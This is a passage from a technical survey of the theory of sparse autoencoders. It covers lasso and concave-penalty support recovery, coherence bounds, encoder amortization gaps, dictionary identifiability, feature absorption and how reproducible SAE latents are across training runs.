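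Tang and colleagues conclude that gradient descent can become trapped at these points. This doesn't follow for all of them, because changing the encoder and decoder together may still improve a point that is optimal in each separately. The assumption that features are rare is also restrictive. The bound on the error from treating features separately is proportional to the square of the expected number of active features per token. When that number reaches 1, the bound equals the largest possible reconstruction error and guarantees nothing. As with the recovery theorem of Cui and colleagues, we can therefore infer little about language models from this result.

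They use the same framework to explain absorption. They prove that if a latent can respond to every breed of dog, some encoder gives one breed, such as border collies, its own latent and leaves the original latent to respond only to the other breeds. This shows that absorption is possible, but not that training prefers it.

To test resampling on a real model, Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Resampling dead latents after 5,000 of the 30,000 training steps led to a lower final loss, which they interpret as an escape from spurious minima. A simpler explanation is that resampling gave the SAE more working latents, which should reduce the loss even if none of the existing ones had been stuck. In their two-feature example, gaining a working latent and escaping the spurious minimum are the same thing.

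## Support recovery with a known dictionary

Even when a penalized objective has only one minimum, the estimate there may include the wrong variables. Support recovery means that the estimate is nonzero for exactly the variables whose true coefficients are nonzero. This is a stricter standard than accurate prediction or a small error in the coefficients. Estimating a true zero as 0.01 barely affects either of those measures, but a researcher who reads latents as features would see a feature that isn't there. We assume here that the dictionary is known and correct, since learning it raises separate problems.

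### When the lasso selects the right columns

Suppose there is no noise and the lasso uses only the columns in the true support A. By the bias formula, its coefficients are off by λ(XₐᵀXₐ)⁻¹s, where s holds their signs, and the residual is λXₐ(XₐᵀXₐ)⁻¹s. A column x outside the support stays at zero if its inner product with this residual is smaller than λ in absolute value. Dividing by λ gives

|xᵀXₐ(XₐᵀXₐ)⁻¹s| < 1

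for every x outside A. Because λ has dropped out, tuning cannot help when the condition fails.

To compute the left-hand side, we regress x on the true columns, flip the sign of each regression coefficient whose column has a negative true coefficient, add the coefficients up, and take the absolute value. We call the result the overlap total of x. Zhao and Yu named the requirement the irrepresentable condition in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* and showed that, apart from a technicality, it is sufficient and almost necessary for the lasso to select the right variables as the sample grows.

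The condition becomes harder to meet as the support grows, because it adds up the overlaps without squaring them. If the true columns are orthonormal, an irrelevant column whose cosine is 0.8 with one of them and 0 with the rest has a total overlap of 0.8 and passes. A column whose cosine is 0.15 with each of ten true columns has a total of 1.5 and fails, even though those ten columns explain only 22.5% of its squared length.

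An inactive column's overlaps with two active columns can cancel when the active columns' coefficients have opposite signs. This kind of cancellation cannot happen in an SAE with nonnegative codes, where every sign in s is positive. But a nonnegative latent can activate only if its column has a positive inner product with the residual, so a column that points away from the active ones will not be wrongly activated.

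Noise adds a minimum-signal condition. For unit-length columns and noise with standard deviation σ, the earlier lasso results that Zhang summarizes essentially require λ to be at least

σ√(2 ln((p − k)/ε))/(1 − θ)

where k is the number of true variables, θ is the largest overlap total and ε is a small constant that controls the probability of error. Each true coefficient must then exceed λ times the largest absolute entry of (XₐᵀXₐ)⁻¹s, plus an allowance for noise. The reason for the division by 1 − θ is that shrinkage has already used up part of the margin that keeps irrelevant columns out. With θ = 0.8, λ must be five times as large as with orthonormal columns, and a larger λ eliminates more of the weak true coefficients.

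### The three-column example

In the earlier example, two perpendicular columns were relevant and a third, irrelevant column had a cosine of 0.6 with each. If the true coefficients are 1, 1 and 0, the third column's overlap total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the lasso cannot find the support at any λ.

| λ | Lasso estimate | Share of ‖y‖² left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0, 0, 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.857, 0.857, 0.071 | 1.1% |
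| 0.01 | 0.986, 0.986, 0.007 | 0.01% |

As λ falls, the prediction and the coefficients approach the truth, but the third coefficient never reaches zero. Raising λ removes the true columns before the third. The third column has an inner product of 1.2 with y, compared with 1 for each true column, so it enters the model first. For λ between 0.7 and 1.2, it is the only column the lasso selects.

As before, MCP has the exact answer as a local minimum. Fan and Lv (2009), in *Non-Concave Penalized Likelihood with NP-Dimensionality*, give three conditions that together guarantee a strict local minimum:

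- For each selected column, the inner product with the residual equals the slope of the penalty, with the coefficient's sign.
- For every other column, the inner product is smaller than the penalty's slope at zero.
- The squared error curves upward on the selected columns faster than the penalty curves downward.

With λ = 0.1 and γ = 3, MCP is flat beyond 0.3. At (1, 1, 0) the residual is zero and both selected coefficients are on the flat part, so all three conditions hold.

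The choice of λ still matters. At λ = 0.3, by our calculation, (0, 0, 1.2) is also a local minimum, although its objective value is higher. A larger γ can rule out such minima. The smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX is about 0.15, so γ = 7 makes the whole objective convex. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is then flat beyond 0.7, and (1, 1, 0) is the only minimum. So a convex objective can find the support here if it is less biased than the lasso.

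### General results for MCP and SCAD

Zhang's main theorem replaces the irrepresentable condition with a condition on eigenvalues. For every set B of up to r columns, the eigenvalues of XᵦᵀXᵦ must lie between two positive constants, c and C. The theorem also requires the following:

- There are at most r/(C/c + ½) true variables.
- γ is at least √(4 + c/C)/c.
- When p is much larger than r, the true coefficients exceed roughly 2γ√C·σ√(2 ln p), plus an allowance for noise.

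Under these conditions, MCP with a suitable λ has a high probability of returning the least squares fit on the true support. The result applies to the solution that Zhang's algorithm finds by starting with all coefficients at zero and following a continuous path until it first reaches the chosen λ.

The conditions are strict. With c = 4/7 and C = 10/7, the support can contain up to r/3 variables, γ must be at least 3.7, and the true coefficients must exceed about 8.8 times σ√(2 ln p). But every method needs some minimum signal. Zhang also proves that if the weakest coefficients are only a quarter of σ√(2 ln(p − k)), every method's worst-case probability of choosing the wrong support is at least 75% as the number of candidate variables goes to infinity.

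Zhang's simulations show how much the bias harms support recovery as the support grows. Each dataset had 300 observations and 200 candidate variables, chosen so that many were correlated, and all nonzero true coefficients had the same magnitude. The table gives the share of 100 datasets in which each method found exactly the right variables, using the best fixed λ for each method.

| True variables | Lasso | SCAD | MCP |
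|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 92% | 98% |
| 20 | 44% | 70% | 97% |
| 40 | 1% | 45% | 83% |

This problem is easier than an SAE's because it has fewer variables than observations, so a shortage of data cannot explain why the lasso fails with 40 true variables.

The year after bounding the error at every local minimum, Loh and Wainwright (2014), in *Support recovery without incoherence*, proved a similar result for the support. For penalties that become flat, such as SCAD and MCP, they showed that with high probability the objective has a single stationary point, which is the least squares fit on the true support. Their theorem does without the irrepresentable condition, but several others remain:

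- The number of observations is at least a constant times k·ln p.
- The rows of X are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails.
- The smallest eigenvalue of that distribution's covariance matrix exceeds the concavity of the penalty, which is 1/γ for MCP.
- The entries of (XₐᵀXₐ)⁻¹ are not too large.
- The true coefficients exceed γλ by a further margin.

The solver must also search a bounded region that contains the true coefficients.

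Their first simulation extends the three-column example. One irrelevant variable is correlated with all k true variables, giving it an overlap total of 2.5. As the sample grew, the error in the coefficients approached zero under all four penalties. The probability of finding the right support rose to 1 for SCAD and MCP but stayed at 0 for L1 and the log penalty.

The log penalty's failure seems to come from its tuning. Loh and Wainwright used log(1 + λ|β|), which in our notation sets δ to 1/λ. With 256 candidates, there were 16 true coefficients of 0.25 each. For any λ below 1, the slope at 0.25 is at least 80% of the slope at zero, so the penalty is close to L1. By our calculation, an overlap total of 2.5 requires the slope at 0.25 to be below 40% of the slope at zero, which a log penalty achieves when δ is below about 0.17.

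The same simulation suggests that the theorem's eigenvalue condition is stricter than necessary. With 16 true variables, SCAD and MCP both succeeded even though their concavity, 0.67, exceeded the smallest eigenvalue, 0.375. However, excessive concavity caused errors in another simulation, where every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 and overlap totals stayed just below 1. The L1 and log penalties found the right support from all 15 random starting points, but SCAD and MCP stopped at several different solutions with the wrong support. For a correlation of 0.8, the theorem requires γ above 5, and the simulation used 1.5.

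### Coherence at the size of an SAE

Checking the irrepresentable condition for every possible support is impractical, but coherence gives a simple bound. If no two columns have an absolute cosine above μ, the overlap total with k active columns is at most

kμ/(1 − (k − 1)μ)

which is below 1 whenever k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. A guarantee based on this bound holds for every support of size k and every combination of signs.

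Consider a dictionary with 32,768 columns in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, puts a floor under the coherence of m unit-length columns in d dimensions:

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

For this dictionary the floor is 0.020, so the guarantee covers at most 25 active latents, fewer than many SAEs use. Shi and colleagues note that when a dictionary has at least twice as many columns as dimensions, the maximum number of active features covered by guarantees of this type grows only as the square root of the number of dimensions.

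In real dictionaries, the largest cosine will be above the floor. We calculate that it would be about 0.125 in a dictionary of random directions of this size, which reduces the guarantee to four active latents. A single pair of columns with a cosine of 0.5 reduces the guarantee to one active latent.

Much of this collapse comes from using only the largest of half a billion cosines. The formula assumes that an inactive column could have a cosine of 0.5 with every active column, although only one pair in the dictionary is that close. If all other cosines are at the Welch floor, adding up the actual cosines gives a guarantee for 13 active latents instead of one. This guarantee is still for the worst case, where every small cosine has the most harmful sign.

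Zhang's simulation shows that coherence guarantees can understate how many variables a method can recover. The reported values of γ imply a coherence of about 0.26, which would guarantee recovery of only two variables. The lasso still found all ten relevant variables in 88% of the datasets that had ten, and MCP found all 40 in 83% of those that had 40.

### Restricted isometry and random dictionaries

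Restricted isometry is a less pessimistic way to limit overlap than coherence. It requires the squared length of every linear combination of up to r columns to be within a factor of 1 ± δ of what it would be if the columns were orthonormal. Small overlaps with different signs can cancel in this measure, whereas coherence arguments add their absolute values. Shi and colleagues report that a suitable condition of this kind guarantees exact recovery by L1 minimization at the k·ln(m/k) scaling from compressed sensing. Random matrices can satisfy it, but checking every set of columns in a trained dictionary is infeasible.

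Restricted isometry is also sensitive to near-duplicates. The Gram matrix of a pair with a cosine of 0.9 has eigenvalues of 0.1 and 1.9, so Zhang's theorem would require γ of at least 20 and would cover at most r/19.5 active latents. With a cosine of 0.5, it would require γ of at least 4.2 and could cover r/3.5. The guarantee for MCP weakens gradually as the largest cosine increases, while the coherence guarantee already covers only one latent at 0.5.

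Average-case results instead concern whether recovery succeeds on a typical problem. Wainwright's *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* proves that the lasso has a sharp threshold for random Gaussian columns, where the probability of finding the support approaches 1 with enough observations and 0 with slightly fewer.

A short calculation shows where this threshold lies. When the columns are random, the signed sum behind an inactive column's overlap total behaves like a normal variable with variance k/(d − k). The largest of m − k such values is about √(2 ln(m − k)) standard deviations, so it stays below 1 if

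d > k + 2k ln(m − k)

This allows about 105 active latents for 2,304 dimensions and 32,768 latents, compared with four under the coherence guarantee for the same random dictionary. The limit is about 175 for the earlier case of 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 latents, where the theory of early false discoveries left the constant unspecified. An SAE with 50 or 100 active latents would be below that limit.

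In theory, concave penalties can recover signals that L1 cannot when the dictionary's columns are random. Sakata and Obuchi calculate that the exact solution remains stable under SCAD and MCP even in cases where the standard algorithm for the Bayes-optimal method fails.

The minimum-signal condition may restrict SAEs more than the number of active latents does. Suppose 50 latents are active with equal strength a, their columns are random, and the residual accounts for 10% of the activation's squared length. If the residual were random noise spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions, σ would be about 0.05a and σ√(2 ln m) about 0.22a. The largest overlap total would be about 0.68, which raises the lasso's λ to about 0.7a. The lasso would then set a latent much weaker than a to zero. MCP can use λ = 0.22a if every active latent is above γλ (0.67a for γ = 3), because it then leaves no shrinkage residual.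 Latents between 0.22a and 0.67a might stay nonzero, but they would be shrunk and the exact guarantee would no longer apply.

Random dictionaries also omit a relationship that probably matters in language models, between which features are active together and which have similar directions. Suppose a text mentions a dog and a cat, and the dictionary has a latent for pets whose column points roughly between the dog and cat columns. The pet column then plays the role of the third column in the example. If related features tend to appear together and have similar directions, such cases will be much more common than in a random dictionary.

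### What a one-pass encoder misses

All of these results describe the solution of an optimization problem, which an SAE's encoder only approximates. Because of this amortization gap, an SAE with the right penalty and a good dictionary may still produce the wrong code.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt prove that an encoder cannot return the right code for every sparse input if it only applies a linear map and then a fixed function to each latent separately. The result holds when there are more latents than dimensions and at least two latents can be active together, even if recovery is possible according to compressed sensing theory.

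Suppose two latents are active, so that the activation is a times column i plus b times column j, and latent i should output a whatever the value of b. If latent i's encoder direction has a nonzero inner product with column j, different values of a can produce the same pre-activation, so the output must be wrong for some of them. The encoder direction must therefore be perpendicular to every column except its own. If this held for all latents, the m columns would be linearly independent, which is impossible in fewer than m dimensions. The argument also works when codes are nonnegative.

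Like the coherence bound, this theorem concerns the worst case. It does not give the size of the error on typical inputs, and an encoder might find the right support even if its values are slightly wrong. We therefore calculated what to expect for 32,768 latents with random dictionary columns in 2,304 dimensions and no noise. The encoder directions equal the dictionary columns, and a latent is active if its input exceeds a threshold.

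With 50 active latents of strength 1, interference from the others has a standard deviation of about 0.15. A threshold of 0.64 gives fewer than one error per token on average, counting both false and missed latents. If 25 of the 50 have strength 0.3 instead, a threshold of 0.3 misses half of the weak latents and includes about 95 false ones. Raising it to 0.45 removes nearly all the false latents but misses about 23 of the 25 weak ones.

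The lasso would recover the support here. Without noise, the irrepresentable condition depends on which latents are active, not on their strengths, and 50 active latents is well below the threshold for random columns. The lasso can subtract the strong latents' contribution, which a one-pass encoder has to treat as noise. If all latents are equally likely to be active, choosing the best linear map for the encoder would reduce this interference by only about 4%.

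Replacing the encoder with an iterative method does not always solve the problem. In the three-column example, the false column has the largest inner product with y. Matching pursuit, a greedy method that repeatedly adds the column with the largest inner product with the residual, therefore selects it first. If the method refits all the selected coefficients after each step, the false column's coefficient becomes zero only once all three columns are selected. With a limit of two, the method would keep the false column and omit a true one. A TopK encoder whose directions equal the columns would make the same mistake.

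### Experiments with stronger encoders

O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its codes and the true ones, after matching latents to features. When they gave the methods the true dictionary, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one hidden layer, scored nearly 10% higher than the usual SAE encoder. Starting from the SAE's codes and improving them by gradient descent on each input gave the highest score. When they instead trained the encoders directly on the true codes, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder, and the gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

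When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding with an L1 penalty scored over 10% higher than the others. Part of this lead may come from sparse coding's ability to output negative values. The true codes followed a normal distribution, so half of their nonzero values were negative, and an encoder that ends in a ReLU cannot output them. The SAE and the MLP share this restriction, so the comparison between them is fairer.

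They also trained three kinds of encoder on 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 16,896 latents and 406 million tokens. The iterative method was a locally competitive algorithm, in which latents suppress one another over 100 steps. They measured interpretability by having one copy of GPT-4o describe each of 500 randomly chosen latents and another predict from the description which examples would activate that latent.

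| Encoder | Normalized squared error | Active latents per token | Dead latents | Median F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | About 0.6 |

The MLP reconstructed the activations more accurately with fewer active latents, and GPT-4o could predict its latents much better. The iterative method had higher error, but it also used about half as many latents per token, so the errors are hard to compare. None of its codes was exactly zero, so its latent count also depends on the cutoff, which excludes values below 0.00001. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimized this method for the scale of the experiment.

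They conclude that an encoder doesn't have to be simple for its latents to be interpretable, and the MLP result supports this. But the result doesn't settle the earlier argument for weak encoders, because a latent can be easy to describe and still play no part in the language model's computation. The experiment also cannot measure support recovery, since there is no list of true features to compare against.

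## Identifiability when the dictionary is learned

In regression, the columns are fixed, so a badly chosen penalty makes only the coefficients wrong. Dictionary learning also fits the columns, and training will change them if that lowers the penalty. A learned dictionary can therefore reconstruct every activation perfectly, with a lower penalty than the true features would give, and still have the wrong columns.

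### When sparse data determine the dictionary

No method can recover the order or scale of a dictionary's columns from data alone, because swapping latents or rescaling a column and its codes inversely leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) defines a decomposition as essentially unique if every other decomposition that satisfies the same constraints differs from it only by reordering and rescaling.

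The classical theorems assume that every data point is an exact combination of at most k columns. One common version has two conditions:

- k is less than half the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent.
- Every subspace spanned by k columns contains at least k + 1 data points, any k of which are linearly independent.

When k = 2, tokens on which latents 1 and 2 are active fill one plane, and tokens on which latents 1 and 3 are active fill another. The planes meet in a line along column 1. Any other dictionary with two active latents per token has to reproduce both planes, so it needs a column along the same line. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) uses a similar argument to prove uniqueness for general k. If latents 1 and 2 always appeared together, there would be only one plane, and many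 pairs of directions within it would fit equally well.

Random columns easily satisfy the spark condition. In 2,304 dimensions their spark is 2,305, which allows up to 1,152 active latents. But a single pair of identical or exactly opposite columns reduces the spark to 2, and the theorem no longer applies. SAEs cannot meet the data condition in practice, because with 50 active latents out of 16,000 it would require data in more than 10^145 subspaces.

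Far fewer samples are needed if the codes are assumed to be random. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* cites results in which roughly r log r samples are enough for r columns, if k is at most of order √r. These results only cover dictionaries with no more columns than dimensions, and most SAEs have more. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves that with noisy data the dictionary is still unique up to an error, if its columns satisfy a spark condition and the codes are diverse enough. It also gives partial guarantees when the learned dictionary has more columns than the true one, which is useful because nobody knows how many features a language model has.

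*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a result that applies the spark condition to SAEs. If a TopK SAE has exactly k active latents and no reconstruction error, encoding and decoding satisfy a round-trip condition that implies a spark above 2k. Real SAEs have reconstruction error, and O'Neill and colleagues proved that an ordinary encoder cannot recover every sparse code correctly.

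All of these theorems assume that the data are sparse combinations of some dictionary's atoms. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) drops this assumption and studies what must be true of any optimal dictionary, an approach that may suit activations better. The theorems also concern the number of nonzero codes and don't show that the true dictionary minimizes an L1 penalty.

### When the penalty favors merged columns

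As we saw with Gated SAEs, one merged column can replace two perpendicular ones when their features fire together. When both fire at strength 1, merging cuts the L1 penalty by 29%, from 2 to 1.41, and halves the L0 penalty. By our calculation, it also halves an MCP that is flat from strength 1 upward, because every latent at or above that strength has the same penalty.

If the two features always fire together at equal strength, merging them into one column loses nothing, and the language model arguably has only one feature. If a feature also fires alone, the merged column recovers only half of that feature's squared length. Merging also causes error when the features' relative strengths vary, because one column can represent only one ratio between them.

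We calculated how often two features must fire together before merging them lowers the loss. The SAE has two latents, the loss includes half the squared error, and the codes are optimal. The first dictionary column stays on the first feature, while the second can stay on the second feature or move toward a merged direction. If the penalty on a strong latent is a constant c, moving the second column lowers the loss when the second feature fires with the first more than (1 − 2c)/(4c(1 − c)) times as often as it fires alone.

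| Penalty | Price of a strong latent | Joint firings needed per lone firing |
|---|---|---|
| L0, weight 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| MCP, λ = 0.1, γ = 3 | 0.015 | 16 |
| L0, weight 0.005 | 0.005 | 50 |

The last two penalties set inputs below 0.1 to zero, as an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 does. That L1 penalty is 0.1 for a latent of strength 1, so merging lowers it by 0.059 per joint firing, compared with 0.015 under MCP. Merging therefore removes a larger share of a concave penalty than of an L1 penalty, but it can remove a smaller absolute amount when the cutoffs are equal.

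L1 also has no threshold below which the columns stay in place. Tilting two columns slightly toward each other lowers the L1 penalty on joint firings in proportion to the angle, while the error on lone firings grows only with the square of the angle, so a small enough tilt always lowers the total loss. If joint firings are as common as lone firings of each feature, the best columns at λ = 0.1 tilt by 4.6 degrees each, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.16 instead of 0. Under the MCP in the table they stay perpendicular, because a small tilt leaves both codes on the flat part of the penalty. So the columns respond to the penalty somewhat as coefficients do. L1 moves them all a little, while a flat penalty leaves them in place until a large move would lower the loss.

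If the SAE has a spare latent, however, it can keep both separate columns and add a merged one for joint firings, which lowers all of these penalties without worsening reconstruction. The only reason not to add the merged column is that the latent may be more useful elsewhere. Shi and colleagues describe work by Makelov and colleagues on data drawn from two Gaussian clusters, where a dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower sum of error and penalty than the best one with two. They also describe an SAE that Leask and colleagues trained on the decoder columns of another SAE. It explained 55% of the columns' variance using about four latents per column, as one would expect if many columns were combinations of simpler ones.

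Too few latents can also cause merging, even without a sparsity penalty. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are features can lower its reconstruction error by combining correlated features, a failure called hedging.

### Feature absorption

If the second feature never fires without the first, as with border collies and dogs in the earlier example of absorption, the merged column adds no reconstruction error and lowers the total loss under any positive sparsity penalty. The "border collie" latent then includes the "dog" direction, and the "dog" latent stays inactive when the "border collie" latent fires.

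Shi and colleagues present a calculation by Chanin and colleagues that moves from the correct solution to the absorbing one without changing the reconstruction. Let w₁ and w₂ be the perpendicular directions of the general and specific features, both with strength 1. For any δ between 0 and 1,

- the first latent has encoder direction w₁ − δw₂ and column w₁
- the second latent has encoder direction w₂ and column w₂ + δw₁.

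When both features are present, the codes are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is w₁ + w₂ for every δ. The L1 penalty falls steadily from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. When we rescale the dictionary columns to unit length, which this version doesn't do, the penalty still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

An L0 penalty stays at 2 until δ reaches 1, then drops to 1. MCP with λ = 0.1 and γ = 3 stays constant until the first code falls below 0.3. So neither penalty gives the SAE an incentive to begin absorption, although both are lower at δ = 1. Whether this makes absorption less common in practice depends on the training method, since SAEs trained with an L0 penalty use approximate gradients.

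Toy experiments with L1-trained SAEs confirm that training can find the absorbing solution. With four perpendicular features and four latents, the SAE recovered all four features when they fired independently. When one feature fired only in the presence of another, a single latent responded to the pair, with an activation of 1.42. If the general feature varied slightly in strength, its latent sometimes fired weakly on the pair as a correction. When the specific feature fired alone 5% of the time, both latents fired on the pair at an L1 coefficient of 0.005, but only one did at 0.02.

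Sharing weights between the encoder and decoder prevented absorption in these experiments, because the absorbing solution needs an encoder direction of w₁ − w₂ paired with a decoder column of w₁. With ten features in nine dimensions, shared weights also left some reconstruction error. This error could be larger in a real SAE, which relies on the difference between encoder and decoder to correct for overlapping columns.

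The best-known example in a language model comes from Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that detects words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fires instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent's column. Across many SAEs, the average absorption rate reached about 35%, and it was higher for wider and sparser SAEs. These rates depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only first-letter spelling.

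### Conditions for a reproducible SAE

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* defines identifiability as agreement between training runs. Two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data should have nearly the same dictionary columns and codes, apart from order and sign. This definition needs no list of true features, but it doesn't require the latents to match the model's features, so two runs can satisfy it even if both absorb "dog" into "border collie" in the same way.

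Two encoders can share a dictionary and still produce different codes. The paper constructs a dictionary in which two different pairs of columns span the same plane, so two encoders can reconstruct every input identically using different latents. This proves that such dictionaries exist but doesn't show that training produces them.

The main theorem has six assumptions, which must hold for both SAEs.

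| Assumption | Can researchers check it on a trained SAE? |
|---|---|
| The columns in any two observed supports, taken together, are close to orthonormal, with a distortion δ below 1 | On a sample of pairs |
| Every latent has two observed supports that share only that latent, and any two latents appear in supports that don't overlap | Yes, by searching stored codes, though rare latents need many tokens |
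| The reconstruction error stays below a small bound on every input | On a sample, and current SAEs fail |
| For each observed support, the codes fill a region of k-dimensional space | Hardly, because the same 40 latents will rarely be active together twice |
| Activations have bounded length | Yes, and normalizing them guarantees it |
| Each code is the least squares fit on its support | Yes, by refitting |

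If all six conditions hold, a single reordering and set of sign changes matches the two dictionaries to within one bound and their codes to within another. Both bounds go to zero as the reconstruction error does. The proof uses the geometry of intersecting planes and allows for error.

The first assumption is a version of restricted isometry that covers only combinations of latents that actually occur. The researchers measure it by the average squared deviation of the eigenvalues from 1. On activations from Pythia-160M, this was 0.183 for a TopK SAE with 40 active latents. We estimate that random columns would give about 0.10, so the trained columns overlap more than random ones. However, the theorem depends on the largest deviation, δ, which would be about 0.75 even for random columns.

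The error bound is the most restrictive assumption. We calculate that, for activations of length one and 40 active latents, the theorem allows an error of at most 0.0066, even if every relevant set of columns is orthonormal. The SAEs in the paper had average squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18 on Pythia-160M, which correspond to errors of about 0.4. This is about 60 times the limit, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.

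The original assumption about diverse codes was too weak to support the conclusion. The researchers discovered this after the paper's acceptance, when they began checking the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, with help from GPT-6 Astra. The original assumption required a batch of tokens with diverse codes that share a support in one SAE, but the proof needs those tokens' codes to share a support in the other SAE too. The repaired assumption holds if the codes for each support spread out smoothly. The researchers consider violations pathological but do not prove that they are rare.

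The sparsity penalty most directly affects whether the least squares assumption holds. L1 violates this assumption because it shrinks coefficients, but a penalty that becomes flat for large coefficients need not violate it.

### How far training runs agree

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained from different seeds, which set the random starting weights and the order of the data. For each pair of SAEs, it matches columns one to one and measures the average absolute cosine between matched columns. It also measures the overlap between supports, the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M.

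| SAE | Squared error | Column cosine | Support overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| AbsTopK with a penalty on overlapping columns | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| The same with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that two TopK SAEs share about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token. Signed codes raised this to about 31. The five-step encoder reconstructed best, but its runs agreed least, although they had been almost identical on synthetic data with random columns. Optimization may be the remaining obstacle.

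Other measurements of agreement vary widely. Leask and colleagues, as summarized by Shi and colleagues, found that 94% of the latents in one SAE with 3,072 latents matched a column from a second run with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable across seeds with 64 active latents per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Training on more tokens generally helped with 64 or 128 active latents but made little difference with 256.

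The same work predicts which latents are stable from statistics of a single run. Six statistics together gave an AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one) of 0.869. Neighbor crowding, a measure of how close other latents are, reached at least 0.81 by itself, while firing frequency alone did much worse. This fits the theory, in which nearly parallel columns are hard to tell apart.

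*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents matter little individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But groups of them lie in low-dimensional subspaces that reappear in other runs. In a synthetic model, SAEs recovered the subspace of a multidimensional feature but learned different directions within it. As in the single-plane example, the data determine the plane but not the columns.

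Agreement between runs can also come from the training setup. Shi and colleagues cite Brzozowski and Chung, who examined archetypal SAEs, a variant with a reputation for stability. The archetypal runs had all started from the same dictionary, and their stability advantage disappeared when they were initialized independently.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalized the squared weights of TopK SAEs to make separate runs agree more. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder direction and its column both had cosines above 0.7 with those of the same latent in another run. On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the shared fraction of live latents from under 2% to about 35%. However, at 40 active latents per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents stayed live. By our calculation, the number of shared latents rose from at most about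 330 to about 600, a much smaller improvement than the rise in the shared fraction. Among latents with a valid explanation, steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would have learned similar features, but they did not train one.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* instead gives the latents a fixed order, which limits the freedom to permute them.

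### Pruning columns with group SCAD

A penalty on weights can also choose the size of the dictionary deliberately. In signal processing, Qu and Wang (2018), in *Simultaneous Sparse Dictionary Learning and Pruning*, applied SCAD to the dictionary and kept an L1 penalty on the codes. Their group SCAD penalty for a column d is

log(1 + SCAD(d₁) + SCAD(d₂) + …)

summed over all columns. A column whose entries are all small shrinks to zero, and the algorithm deletes it. If a column has some large entries, the logarithm reduces the pressure on its small ones.

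In Qu and Wang's synthetic test, each signal combined three of ten true columns, with added noise. Starting from 50 columns, the method ended with 10.07 to 10.36 on average, depending on the noise level. The method also deletes one of any two columns with a correlation above 0.95, but Qu and Wang say that this mainly saves time. On real images with little noise, the method reduced 256 columns to between 86 and 178 and removed the noise about as well as two standard methods that kept all 256. With the strongest noise, it pruned almost no columns.

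In an SAE, the penalty would have to act on the encoder or on a separate scale for each latent, because a column of fixed length one cannot shrink to zero. Rare features are a greater problem, because the benefit of keeping a column grows with the number of tokens that use it, but its penalty does not. Pruning could therefore remove rare features along with useless latents. Every column in the synthetic test appeared in about 30% of the signals, whereas an SAE latent may fire on one token in a million. Pruning also cannot separate columns that have already merged, and a smaller dictionary makes hedging more likely.

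### Columns that match but latents that do not fire

A latent may fail to detect a feature even if its column points in exactly the right direction. Bal tested this on the toy model with eight dimensions, which represented 22 features well. For each feature, Bal found the SAE column with the largest absolute cosine to the feature's direction, presented the feature alone, and checked whether that column's latent fired. Bal then set the latent to zero to see whether this changed the model's output.

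In a well-trained TopK SAE, all 22 features matched a latent with a cosine above 0.90, but two of those latents never fired, despite cosines above 0.999. In a poorly trained SAE, 18 features met the same threshold, and three of their latents never fired. Bal reports in the abstract that in an earlier run, the latents never fired for up to 77% of the features that met the threshold. The 77% is 17 of 22, but the 22 include every matched pair, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having met the threshold.

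All the silent latents in the second run were silent for the same reason. The toy model stored some features in pairs with opposite directions. A column aligned with one feature in a pair has an absolute cosine near 1 with both, but its latent fires for only one because its activation cannot be negative. Forcing the latent to a negative value still strongly raised the other feature's output, so the column could be used to steer toward a feature that the latent could not detect.

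This is partly due to a flaw in the matching rule. Some of the SAE's 128 latents must have represented the two missing features, because we estimate that losing both would add about 0.03 to the squared error, and the total error for this type of SAE was only 0.011. A signed cosine would have ruled out the false matches.

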